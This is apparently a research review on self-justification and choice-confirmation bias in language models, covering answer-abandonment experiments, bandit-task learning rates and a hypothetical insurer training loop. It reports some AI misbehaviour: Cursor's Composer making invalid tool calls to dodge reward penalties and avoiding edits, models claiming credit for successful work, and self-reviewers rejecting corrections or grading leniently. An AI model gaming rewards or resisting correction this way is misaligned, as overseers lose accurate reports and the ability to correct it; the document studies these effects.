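The content of the rationale may not matter much. In the Claude models, text of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument provided much of the same protection. Huang and Zhang also tested filler without that claim in Haiku and Luna. Real arguments clearly did better than this filler only in Haiku, where they gave 14.2 points more protection against the user's opinion. The comparison in Luna isn't very fair, because its filler was more than twice as long as its rationale.

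Rationales had a larger effect when nobody disagreed. The researchers also planted verdicts that a model gave only occasionally, then asked the question again. A model that ignored the planted verdict would have returned to its usual one 79% of the time. The models did so about 42% of the time after a verdict planted without a rationale, and 31% after one with a rationale. When the models faced disagreement, the rationale made little difference to how often they abandoned these unusual verdicts.

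It can be sensible for a model to keep an answer it has reasoned out, such as when it trusts its earlier working on a multiplication problem. The researchers tested this on arithmetic problems in which a program updates two counters over many rounds. Disagreement made Sonnet 4.6 abandon a correct answer 4 to 6 points more often when they gave it the answer with every step shown, and 17 to 32 points more often when they gave it just the result.

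Showing the steps also made Sonnet less likely to abandon wrong answers. When an error was planted in one round, including the derivation reduced the effect of two kinds of objection by 29 and 41 points, compared with stating only the wrong result. But Sonnet still corrected the flawed derivation in 57% and 38% of its replies to those objections, and abandoned the sound one in only 6% and 4%. It was evidently doing some checking, which would be less likely if it were simply defending its answer. A correct derivation had no clear benefit on a new set of problems, so the benefit may depend on the details of the task.

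### Defending a choice or completing a text

In most human writing, an explanation that follows an answer supports that answer. A model that has learned this pattern will write reasons supporting whatever answer it has just read or written, whether or not the answer is its own. Most of the experiments above fit that account. In Hu and Qu's experiment, the models dropped their own correct answers, which were still in the conversation, and then argued for the replacements instead of defending their original choices.

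One result looks more self-serving. Wang and colleagues showed models records of coding tasks and asked whether they had written the replies. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim the successful attempts than the failed ones. This resembles a person taking credit for success and blaming failure on someone else, but there is a more innocent explanation. A model that usually solves such tasks could reasonably treat success as a sign that the work is its own. Telling it that it had solved fewer of these tasks than the other possible author would help to separate the two, because the innocent explanation predicts that the preference for successes would then reverse. (Training can also produce self-serving reasoning, but these models were responding only to what was in the prompt.)

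A more direct test would choose at random which answer to plant, then attribute it either to the model itself or to another model with the same accuracy. The user would ask the model to explain the answer in half of the conversations and to check it for mistakes in the rest. A model that was only completing the text should do what the user asked, regardless of who had supposedly written the answer. A model defending its choice should be less critical of its own answers, even when checking them, and more likely to invent facts to support them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* gives some reason to expect ownership to matter, since attributing an answer to another model removed the bias towards keeping it. But that study measured which answers the model kept, not the reasons it gave.

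Even a clear effect of ownership would not show whether a model is defending its choice or only completing a plausible text. People often defend their own answers in writing, and a model could have learned to imitate them. The output would look the same in both cases, so researchers would have to look inside the model. They could, for example, remove the internal sign of ownership that Li and colleagues found, leave the words "your answer" in the prompt, and see whether the defence disappears.

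## Learning more from outcomes that favour one's own choice

A person can overrate a past choice without defending it. Suppose a commuter picks one of two routes to work that take equally long on average. If she takes more notice of the days when her route is quick than when it is slow, she will gradually come to think it is faster. Psychologists call this choice-confirmation bias, the tendency to learn more from outcomes that support one's choice than from outcomes that count against it. They usually study it with gambling tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between two options and learn from experience how often each one pays.

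### How two learning rates create a preference

The standard model of such learning keeps an estimate, V, of what each option is worth. After a payoff r, the prediction error is r − V, the difference between what the learner got and what it expected. The learner then moves its estimate by a fraction of that error, called the learning rate, α:

new V = V + α(r − V)

If the estimate V is 0.5 and the learning rate α is 0.2, a payoff of 1 raises the estimate to 0.6 and a payoff of 0 lowers it to 0.4. With a single rate for both outcomes, the estimate for an option that pays 1 half the time stays around 0.5, the option's true average payoff.

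Now suppose the learner uses a learning rate of 0.3 when the chosen option does better than expected and 0.1 when it does worse. From 0.5, a win raises the estimate to 0.65, but a loss lowers it only to 0.45. The estimate tends to rise until the average gain from a win equals the average drop from a loss. Wins and losses are equally common, so this happens when the estimate, V, satisfies 0.3(1 − V) = 0.1V. This gives V = 0.75, so the learner estimates a 75% chance of winning when the true chance is 50%.

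Some tasks also show the outcome of the option that was not chosen. A win for that option counts against the choice, so the learning rates swap to 0.1 for wins and 0.3 for losses. The option's estimated value, V, settles where 0.1(1 − V) = 0.3V, or V = 0.25. The learner therefore values one option at three times the other, even though the two are identical. Which one it overrates depends mostly on early luck.

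The gap then affects the learner's next choice. In most of these models, the probability of choosing option A over option B is 1/(1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))), where a higher β means that the learner follows its value estimates more strictly. With β = 5 and a gap of 0.5, the learner chooses the option it values more 92% of the time.

### Experiments with people

Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) tested two groups of 20 people in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*. One group saw only the payoff of the option they had chosen, while the other saw the payoffs of both options. In one condition, both options paid half the time. In another, one paid 75% of the time and the other 25%. In a third, the rates were 83% and 17%, and they swapped after 12 trials. The researchers then estimated the learning rates that best reproduced each person's choices.

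In the first group, the fitted learning rate was higher after better-than-expected payoffs. The second group showed the same pattern for chosen options and the reverse for rejected ones. A model with two learning rates, one for outcomes that supported the choice and one for outcomes that didn't, described the second group better than a model with four.

To compare individuals, the researchers divided the difference between a person's two rates by their sum. Rates of 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.5, and equal rates give 0. The more biased half of the second group averaged 0.72 and the less biased half 0.36, so the threefold imbalance in the example above is fairly typical of the fitted results. More biased people also settled more firmly on one option when both paid equally often.

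But researchers can only infer learning rates from choices, and other ways of learning can produce similar choices. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, points out that an unbiased learner should adjust its estimates less as it gathers evidence. If it starts with no information, its learning rate should be 1/3 for the first outcome, 1/4 for the second and 1/23 for the twenty-first. Godara simulated such learners and fitted the usual model, which assumes that learning rates never change. The fitted model showed a confirmation bias even though the learners had none. Both a bias and a shrinking learning rate make a learner switch choices less often, and a model with fixed rates can account for the lack of switching only by adding a bias. When Godara reanalysed the data of Palminteri and colleagues, the unbiased model fitted most participants best after a penalty for complexity, though Godara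 doesn't conclude that people are unbiased.

People may also repeat earlier choices out of habit, whatever the outcome. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran simulated learners who did this but learned equally from good and bad news. The simulations were based on ten published experiments, and the standard analysis produced a false confirmation bias in nearly all of them, even when it included a term for habit. In one design, the false bias took about 7,000 choices to disappear, while the real experiments usually had between 200 and 400.

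Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore tested whether the bias in each of the ten human experiments was larger than habit alone would produce. It was larger in five of them. Of the two experiments by Palminteri and colleagues, only the one that showed both payoffs was among the five. The ten experiments combined still gave clear evidence of a bias, with a difference of around 0.1 between the two learning rates. People probably learn more from outcomes that favour their choices, but by less than the early studies suggested.

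### Whether the bias can help

Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz argued from simulations that this bias can improve choices when payoffs are noisy. Suppose one option pays 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the learner sees both payoffs. An unbiased learner values them at about 0.6 and 0.4 and, with β = 5, picks the better option only 73% of the time because the gap is small. A learner with learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1 that already favours the better option overestimates its value at about 0.82 and underestimates the other at about 0.18. This wider gap leads it to pick the better option 96% of the time.

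A biased learner may favour the worse option. It then values that option at about 0.67 and the better one at 0.33, and picks the worse one 84% of the time. On these rough figures, the bias helps only if the learner favours the better option more than about 71% of the time. That is plausible, since the better option produces more wins to learn from, but it becomes less likely if the rewards keep changing.

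Godara argues that such simulations handicap the unbiased learner by holding its learning rate constant. A learner that lowers its rate as evidence builds up also avoids overreacting to a single loss, and its estimates end up correct. The bias may therefore be a useful substitute for adjusting the rate when a learner can't do so, which is a weaker claim than that bias is good in general. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* extends the case for the bias to learners that work together.

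### Tests on early language models

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, gave similar tasks to Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model. The prompt described four casinos, each with two slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing, and listed the result of every earlier play. Claude then named the machine it would play next. Any learning took place within the context window.

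Across 50 simulated runs, the fitted learning rates averaged 0.87 for better-than-expected payoffs and 0.10 for worse ones. If we count the prize as 1, a win would raise a machine's estimated value from 0.50 to about 0.94, and a loss on the next play would lower it only to 0.84. People had shown a smaller bias in the same task. In a second experiment, the prompt also gave the payoff of the machine that Claude had not played. Claude learned more from that machine's payoffs when they were worse than expected, as people do.

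In the third experiment, the record attributed some plays to Claude ("you played Machine H") and others to "someone else". The fitted learning rates for Claude's own plays were 0.35 after good news and 0.08 after bad news, while a single rate best described the data for the other player's plays. An earlier human study led by Chambon also found no bias when people observed the results of choices they had not made.

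The bias applied only to choices labelled as the model's own, which looks like self-justification, but a habit of repeating one's own plays could produce the same pattern, since someone else's plays would not strengthen that habit. Schubert and colleagues did not include habit in their fits. The two kinds of play also differed in more than who chose, because the prompt said that the other player's winnings would not count towards the total.

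Schubert and colleagues also trained small neural networks from scratch to earn as much as possible in these tasks. The networks outperformed both Claude and people, and their fitted learning rates showed the same three patterns. The researchers took this as a sign that biased learning is rational in these tasks. Yet they also describe such networks as close to ideal Bayesian learners, and an ideal learner should draw the same conclusion from a win whoever played the machine. A simpler explanation, based on Godara's work, is that the networks were nearly unbiased and the fixed-rate model made them look biased. The fixed-rate model could also account for some of Claude's apparent bias.

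Godara proposes a test for people that would also work for models. After a learner has settled on one of two machines that each pay half the time, the experimenter teaches it about a third that pays 60% of the time. A learner that values its favourite at 0.75 should stay with it, while an unbiased learner should prefer the new machine. Ideally, someone else would play the third machine during the teaching stage, so that the same bias doesn't inflate its value. Researchers could also ask a language model to estimate how often each machine pays.

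*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) found a similar imbalance across GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral, using five tasks that showed the payoffs of both chosen and rejected options. The fitted learning rates averaged 0.48 for outcomes that supported the model's choice and 0.17 for outcomes that didn't. A learner with those rates would value a chosen option at about 0.74 if it paid half the time, almost the same as in the worked example.

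Hayes and colleagues also found that models undervalue good options they have seen paired with better ones. In one task, a machine that paid about $24 always appeared beside one that paid $21, and a machine that paid about $27 appeared beside one that paid $30. Anyone who had learned the amounts would choose the $27 machine over the $24 one. When the researchers mixed up the pairs, 72% of the models' choices went to machines that had usually paid more than their original partners, compared with 62.5% for a perfect player. The figure rose to 93% when the prompt had stated which machine paid more in each round.

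A rejected option can therefore look worse than it is simply because the model judges it against the option it was paired with. In earlier work by the same team, this second bias almost disappeared when they told models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing.

### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 tested more recent models. In one of them, *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model chose 100 times between two planets that each had gold 25% of the time. At the least random setting, the models picked the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. People in a comparable task split their choices about evenly.

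Choice-confirmation bias predicts this behaviour, but an unbiased learner can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it starts by valuing both planets at 0 and always visits the one with the higher value. After a single win on planet X, later losses bring X's value closer to 0 but never to 0, so the learner never goes back to Y. Wang and colleagues fitted only one learning rate per run, so their results can't show whether the models also discounted losses.

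Their second study, *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), did fit separate learning rates for wins and losses. In it, language models made 250 choices between two planets. Each choice won or lost 100 coins, and the better planet changed from time to time. The table shows results for the version where these changes followed a fixed order. Each pair of numbers gives the learning rate after a win, then after a loss. The last column comes from a learning model that assumes the learner also updates the planet it didn't choose, as if that planet would have had the opposite result.

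| Learner | Switched after a loss | Rates, chosen planet only | Rates, both planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 0.42, 0.03 | 0.47, 0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.37, 0.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1% | 0.20, 0.12 | 0.26, 0.08 |
| People | 49.5% | 0.94, 0.76 | 0.98, 0.50 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 shows a very large imbalance, and GPT-5.2 a smaller one. Whether Gemini 3 Flash has any depends on which version of the learning model is right. All three language models switched after a loss much less often than people did, although the human data come from a separate study. Neither version of the learning model allows for habit, which may matter most for DeepSeek-V3.2. It switched after only one loss in 29, so it may hardly be using the payoffs.

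The prompts also required a single-letter answer with no explanation, and a model that first counted the wins and losses might do better. These three models date from late 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

Other work suggests that the size of the bias depends on the task. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that in 78% to 91% of decisions, models made the same choice as a simple player guided by recent outcomes. The models relied on recent outcomes much more heavily than people did. Such a player should readily abandon an option after a bad result, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to discount bad results.

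The way the task reports payoffs also matters. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that negative rewards made models explore much more than equivalent positive ones. Payoffs of −1 and 0 carry the same information as payoffs of 0 and 1, but a model may have learned from its training text that a negative score means something has gone wrong. This may help explain why Claude v1.3's rates differed by a factor of nearly nine when a losing play scored 0, but by a factor of about four when it lost a point, although the two tasks also differed in other ways. Some newer models still learn less from losses than from wins, but the evidence is too uneven to treat this as a general property of language models.

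### A preference without a conflict

Choice-confirmation bias can make a chosen option look better and a rejected one look worse, as in Brehm's experiment with household products. But this can happen without dissonance, the cause that Festinger proposed. The learner in the worked example stores only one number for each option and has two learning rates. It has no beliefs about itself that a bad choice could contradict, and nothing that corresponds to a wish to look right.

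The two explanations also differ on when ratings should change. Brehm's participants changed their ratings after choosing a product but before they could use it. A learner with two learning rates updates its ratings only after an outcome, so a shift immediately after the choice would need another explanation. Experimenters could distinguish the explanations by asking for ratings once right after the choice and again after each outcome.

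The accounts are most similar on freedom of choice, since both people and Claude v1.3 seemed to lose the bias when someone else had chosen. But a learning rule with two rates for one's own actions and one rate for everyone else's would produce the same result without any discomfort.

Choice-confirmation bias also differs from a model's tendency to stick with an answer it can see. The models in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* gave too much weight to contrary advice, whereas a learner with choice-confirmation bias underweights contrary evidence.

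## How a bias towards past decisions could grow through training

The language models in these gambling tasks learned only within the context window. Training on the same choices would change their weights. The changed models would then make the next set of choices, so a small bias could grow from one version to the next.

Suppose an insurer uses a language model for borderline claims, which the model can either settle or send for investigation. The loop has six steps:

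1. The model decides whether to settle or investigate.
2. It writes an explanation.
3. The insurer stores a decision record, which contains the decision, usually the explanation and sometimes the outcome.
4. Staff, customers' reactions, a fixed rule or the model itself determine which records to use for training.
5. Training on the selected records updates the model's weights. Because the model wrote the records, this is a form of self-training.
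6. The updated model decides the next claims, which produces new records.

The result depends mostly on how the records are selected. The table shows several versions of the loop over three rounds. The numbers are invented, on the assumption that training works exactly as intended.

| Version of the loop | What the figures show | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on every record | Claims settled | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
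| Approve 90% of "settle" records and 60% of "investigate" records | Claims settled | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| Favour the most common decision | Claims settled | 60% | 65% | 71% | 80% |
| Outsiders correct half of all errors | Wrong decisions | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| The same, but the model rejects 60% of corrections | Wrong decisions | 20% | 16% | 12.8% | 10.2% |

### Training on every record

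If the model settles 60% of borderline claims and the insurer trains the next version on every record, that version should also settle about 60%. Even if the model defended each decision at length, its defences didn't affect which records went into training.

The share of claims the model settles can still change by chance. If a model settles 60% of claims, the number of settlements in 100 of its records typically differs from 60 by about five, so the next model might learn from 55 or 65. The share has no tendency to return to 60% afterwards. After 50 rounds of 100 records each, the standard deviation of the share would be about 31 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for rounds of 10,000 records. Eventually the model would make the same decision every time. The probability that it ends up always settling is 60%, the same as its starting share.

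Biologists call this kind of drift neutral evolution. *Neutral evolution* (2011) proposes it as a null model for language change, a baseline for what copying alone would produce. Copying alone could likewise make a model's decisions more uniform over several rounds of training on a small set of records, so greater uniformity isn't enough to show that anything favoured those decisions.

### Approving some decisions more than others

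Now suppose the model reviews its own records and approves 90% of its settlements but only 60% of its investigations. Out of 100 records, it approves 54 of the 60 settlements and 24 of the 40 investigations. Settlements make up 54 of the 78 approved records, or 69%. If the next model settles 69% of claims and applies the same approval rates, settlements rise to 77% of approved records.

If the model approved 90% of both kinds of decision, it would keep 54 settlements and 36 investigations, and the share of settlements would stay at 60%. Favouring all its past decisions equally, just because it made them, therefore wouldn't change the share. The share changes only if the bias favours one kind of decision more than the other.

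The bias could grow if the model excuses bad outcomes more often after one decision than after the other. Suppose settling and investigating each turn out well 60% of the time, and the model approves every record with a good outcome. If it also excuses three-quarters of the bad outcomes when it settled, but none when it investigated, it approves 90% of the records where it settled and 60% of those where it investigated. If it excuses three-quarters of the bad outcomes for both decisions, both approval rates are 90%.

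A bias towards past decisions can even slow the growth of a preference. Suppose the model reconsiders each claim from scratch, again settling 60% of the time, and approves only the records that match its new decision. It approves 60% of settlements and 40% of investigations, so the share of settlements rises from 60% of all records to 69% of approved ones. If the bias leads it to also approve half of the records it now disagrees with, it approves 80% of settlements and 70% of investigations, and the share rises only to 63%. If it approves every record, the share stays at 60%.

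In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) derived a general version of this arithmetic for image generators. Users of these programs often see several images and keep one, which can end up in the next model's training data. If users choose from very many images, each image's share is multiplied by a weight that depends on how much they like it, then divided by the average weight. After many rounds, only the most-liked kinds of image remain.

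The effect is weaker when the reviewer chooses from fewer records. If a reviewer compared two of the insurer's records at a time, with weights of 0.9 for settlements and 0.6 for investigations, they would choose a settlement over an investigation 60% of the time. The share of settlements would then rise from 60% to about 65% in the first round, instead of to 69%.

Ferbach and colleagues also analysed what happens when each round includes data from outside the loop. If half of the insurer's training records always came from human adjusters who settle 60% of borderline claims, and the other half from the approved records, the share would level off at about 68%, so the bias would still have an effect but would not keep growing.

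### Rewarding the most common answer

Some training methods reward a model for agreeing with itself. They are attractive when the right answers aren't available, because they need no human marking. One method samples several answers to a maths problem and rewards those that match the most common one. This can make the model increasingly likely to repeat its earlier answers, even though the training doesn't involve reviewing or defending them.

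In the table's third row, each round multiplies the log-odds of settling by 1.5. A share of 60% has log-odds of about 0.405, which the first round raises to 0.608, or a share of 65%. Two more rounds give 71% and 80%. Whichever decision is more common at the start becomes more common each round, so if the model had started by settling 40% of claims, the share would fall to 35%, 29% and 20%.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) works out the effects of several such rewards. In its equations, β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous version. If each round of training continues until the model has fully adapted to a majority-vote reward, the round adds 1/β to the majority answer's log-odds rather than multiplying them. For example, adding 0.203 each round would raise the majority answer's probability from 60% to 65%, then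 69%, then 73%.

A different reward, based on how probable the model found its own output, does multiply the log-odds. For two outputs of the same length, L, the multiplier is 1 + 1/(βL), which equals 1.5 when βL is 2. In practice, training usually takes a small step before sampling new answers, so each round moves the model only part of the way. Even so, He and colleagues showed that the majority answer's probability approaches 100%, provided that each step raises it and the majority answer never changes.

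In a small sample, the majority answer can differ by chance from the answer the model gives most often overall. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this sampling error from a bias in the model's true majority. If the model settles 60% of claims, nine samples will contain more investigations than settlements about 27% of the time, but 99 samples will do so only about 2% of the time. If the model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

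### Rejecting corrections

The last two rows of the table concern errors. The model gets 20% of claims wrong, and outside auditors correct half of its errors each round. If training fixes every corrected error and causes no new ones, the error rate falls to 10% after one round. But if the model checks the corrections before training and rejects 60% of them to defend its original decisions, only 40% take effect, so each round removes a fifth of the errors. The rate then falls to 16% after one round and takes a little over three rounds to reach 10%.

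The delay becomes a lasting gap if new errors keep appearing. Suppose changes in the claims add two percentage points to the error rate each round. It then settles at 4% if every correction takes effect and at 10% if the model rejects 60% of them.

In these figures, the auditors get a fresh chance of catching each error in every round. If they keep missing the same errors, progress stops. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check solutions to school maths problems without access to the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, and 55% of those from a version with 14 billion. They attribute the increase to the larger model's subtler mistakes.

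Their theory predicts that training only on the errors a checker catches will leave an error rate of roughly the starting rate multiplied by the share of errors the checker misses. With a starting rate of 20%, that would be about 2% for the smaller model and 11% for the larger one. The prediction is unconfirmed, because their own training loop made the models worse.

A stronger checker can reduce the problem, but it can also reject correct answers. On harder problems, a 7-billion-weight model got 39% of answers wrong. GPT-4.1, as the checker, missed only about 5% of these errors, but it rejected 46% of all answers, so many of the rejected answers must have been correct.

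The checker's mistakes can also become the model's. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical model generates data, a checker rejects whatever looks inconsistent with its estimate of the true value, and the next model learns from the rest. The first rounds can improve the model because the checker removes noise, but in the long run the model converges on the checker's estimate. If the true value is 10, the checker's estimate is 12 and the model starts at 5, the model could get closer to 10 for a while and then move past it towards 12. A stricter checker changes how fast this happens but not the value the model converges on.

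The effect of self-justification on the loop therefore varies. It amplifies a preference if it makes one kind of decision more likely to pass selection than another, and it slows learning if it blocks corrections. If it favors all decisions equally, the share of each kind of decision doesn't change, but the mistakes remain.

Training may also change how the model reviews its records. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes this problem for a single model that both produces answers and scores them. The model's reward can rise because its answers improve or because it scores them more leniently, and the training objective doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose the insurer's model approved 90% of settlements and 60% of investigations in the first round, but 95% and 90% in the second. The share of settlements would rise from 69% to only 70%, instead of the 77% it would reach if the approval rates stayed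 the same. The preference for settling would grow more slowly, but the review would catch few bad decisions.

### What happens when each model learns from the last

Real learners have preferences of their own about what to learn from a record, unlike the models described so far. Cognitive scientists have studied the consequences in work on iterated learning, where one learner observes some behaviour, learns from it, and then produces behaviour for the next learner to observe.

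*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses chains of learners who follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives to every possible language before hearing any speech, and updates it using what the previous learner said. If learners then pick a language at random according to these updated probabilities, the probability that a learner far down the chain speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke.

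Their simplest example has two languages, each with one word that applies to only some objects. A learner sees one object and finds out whether the previous learner used the word for it. The learner then chooses a language and labels a new object for the next learner. Suppose the languages agree about half of the objects, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and every learner has a 60% prior for language 1. If the first speaker uses language 2, the probability that a learner chooses language 1 is 36% after one generation, 50% after two and 56% after three, and it approaches 60% after that.

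If learners instead always choose the most probable language, they end up speaking language 1 about 95% of the time. This happens because half of the objects give no information about which language the speaker used. In those cases, a learner who picks at random chooses language 1 60% of the time, while one who picks the most probable option always chooses it. With this amount of noise and overlap, the long-run figure would be the same for a prior of 51% or 90%. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, likewise found that transmission can turn weak biases into strong regularities.

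If the theory holds for decision records, early decisions will eventually stop influencing the loop. For example, if the insurer's model has a built-in leaning towards investigation, later models will return to that leaning even after an early run of settlements. This is nearly the opposite of a bias towards past decisions, but both could look like a steadily growing preference if only the later rounds were observed. Running the loop twice, starting once with mostly settlements and once with mostly investigations, would distinguish them.

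The theory depends on several assumptions:

- Every learner has the same prior and uses the same methods of learning and producing data.
- Each learner receives data only from the previous generation. (The result also holds for the proportions in a very large population whose members learn from one another.)
- Learners know how likely each language is to produce what they observe.
- The chain can move between all the languages. If two languages never agreed and speakers never made mistakes, whichever came first would last forever.
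- Nothing selects which data to pass on. Griffiths and Kalish warn that selection could easily break their result.

Training on deployment records can violate most of these assumptions. If a company keeps updating its latest model, each generation starts from a different point, because the model has already been trained on earlier records. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) avoided this in its self-training experiments by restarting from the same original model each time and passing on only the text. The insurer's loop also includes a selection step, so the preferences of whoever selects the records can outweigh the model's prior.

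It is also unclear which kind of Bayesian learner a language model resembles, if either. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes models that choose at random according to their beliefs from models that choose deterministically. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can be understood as a search for the single most probable hypothesis. But for a language model, that hypothesis could be "settle 60% of claims", so training wouldn't necessarily turn a 60% preference into a 95% one.

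### What explanations add to a record

A record that contains only the decision "settle" can teach a model to settle similar claims. Adding an explanation can also affect whether the record passes review. In Rajput and colleagues' experiment, the checking model received each solution's working and answer, and sometimes accepted wrong working that looked convincing. Researchers could measure how much the working affected its judgments by having the same model check the answers alone.

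If the record does enter training, its explanation may affect decisions about other claims. Suppose the model settles a claim more or less by chance, then explains that the claimant has been a customer for ten years, although that didn't cause the decision. After training on thousands of such records, the model may start to settle claims because the claimant is a long-standing customer, including claims it would previously have sent for investigation.

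Cushman's account of human rationalisation implies that such a reason helps only if the original act carried useful information. If the insurer's model had learned from experience that long-standing customers rarely make false claims, its explanation might make that knowledge easier to use elsewhere. But if it had settled the claim by chance, training on the explanation would only teach it an unfounded rule.

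Rewards that depend only on the final answer don't filter out bad explanations. In He and colleagues' analysis of majority voting, training multiplies the probability of every response that reaches the majority answer by the same amount, however good its reasoning. Suppose 30% of the insurer's settlements come with a poor explanation. If settlements rise from 60% to 80% of decisions, poorly explained settlements rise from 18% to 24% of decisions and remain 30% of settlements.

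Researchers could test what explanations contribute by training three copies of a model on the same decisions. One copy would train on the decisions alone, another on the decisions with their original explanations, and the third on the decisions with explanations swapped between records that have the same decision. If explanations mattered only because they made records look convincing to a reviewer, the three copies should decide new claims the same way. If the model learned rules from the explanations, the copies should differ most on claims where those rules apply.

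### Whether the model still treats the decisions as its own

In a conversation, a model can see that an earlier answer appears in its own turn, or read a phrase such as "your previous answer". Training on a record doesn't automatically preserve this connection between an answer and the model that gave it. When a model learns by imitating text, the change to its weights depends on the text and its current weights, so the same record would have had the same effect if a human adjuster had written it.

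Authorship can still matter indirectly. A model can usually predict its own writing better than someone else's, so it may learn less from training on its own. Reinforcement learning methods also often work best on outputs from the current version of the model. Neither effect requires the model to remember making the decision.

Ownership could matter most clearly in the selection step. Models can be more lenient towards work they believe is their own, and a model reviewing its records may see a label identifying who wrote them. That leniency can affect which records enter training even if the label is then removed. But as the approval example shows, the leniency will change the share of settlements only if it helps settlements more than investigations.

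Training could also teach a general habit of defending decisions. If the training data includes thousands of records in which the model insists that it was right after a customer objects, the next model may learn to insist too, even about decisions that no earlier model made. This habit could make later corrections harder, even if the model has no attachment to any particular past decision.

To test whether ownership affects what a model learns, researchers could train three copies on identical records labelled "your decision", "another model's decision" or nothing at all, then ask each copy about new, unlabelled claims. A stronger preference for the past decisions in the "your decision" copy would suggest that the label had affected what it learned. If the copies differed only when the old records were back in the context window, training with the label would not have produced a lasting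 preference.

### Systems already trained on their own interactions

Much of this loop already exists. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, trains its Composer model on interactions with customers. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts customers' reactions into rewards. It then updates all of the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so customers could use several successive versions in one day.

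The short cycle keeps the training data close to what the current model would produce. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. In a comparison run with customers, the training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

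One problem Cursor encountered while training Composer shows how much the rule for selecting training examples matters. Composer sometimes has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Since failing a task could lower its reward, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them against the model.

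In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by not editing. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Asking is often sensible, but the reward never encouraged Composer to go back to editing. The rate of edits would have kept falling sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

Neither problem is self-justification, because Composer wasn't defending an earlier decision. In the loop Cursor describes, the model acts, the company records and scores the interaction, and the updated model acts again. Edits are judged by users' reactions rather than by Composer's own review of its past work, so the loop has a source of correction outside the model. A persuasive explanation could still influence those reactions, for instance by convincing a user to keep a faulty edit until after Cursor has recorded the user's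 response.

Other companies sell similar training loops. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory lets customers connect an openly available model to their applications, collect feedback on its work and retrain it automatically. Its customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use the platform to train models in contract analysis and business valuation. A news report is weaker evidence than Cursor's description of its own system, but these uses are closer to the insurer's example. A poor valuation with a good explanation could go unnoticed for much longer than a faulty code edit, which may soon break a program. Trajectory's founders say that people remain in control of the training, so the result will depend partly on whether those people can recognise a bad decision that the model has explained well.

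## What training on a model's own outputs has been found to do

Researchers have tested several parts of the insurer's hypothetical loop. Some have trained models on first-person text to see what beliefs result. Others have trained models over several rounds on the models' own writing or rewarded actions. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that runs the whole loop and varies whether the records name the model as the decision-maker.

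### From reactions to beliefs

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model trained on someone's reactions to events also picks up the belief behind them. They used six beliefs from cognitive behavioural therapy: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 340 short reactions to everyday events, answering questions such as "What went through your mind?" The reactions rarely named the belief. They then trained ten models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on one set of reactions at a time.

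The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire with 96 situations, each followed by six possible replies, one per belief. They recorded which reply each model assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length. They focused on five kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how the speaker copes with an event or explains it. Before training, the models chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief between 31% and 41% of the time.

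The training also affected an unrelated task, answering factual questions. When they had to give an answer, models trained on "incapable" reactions and models trained on "capable" ones were equally accurate. When "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both groups could answer.

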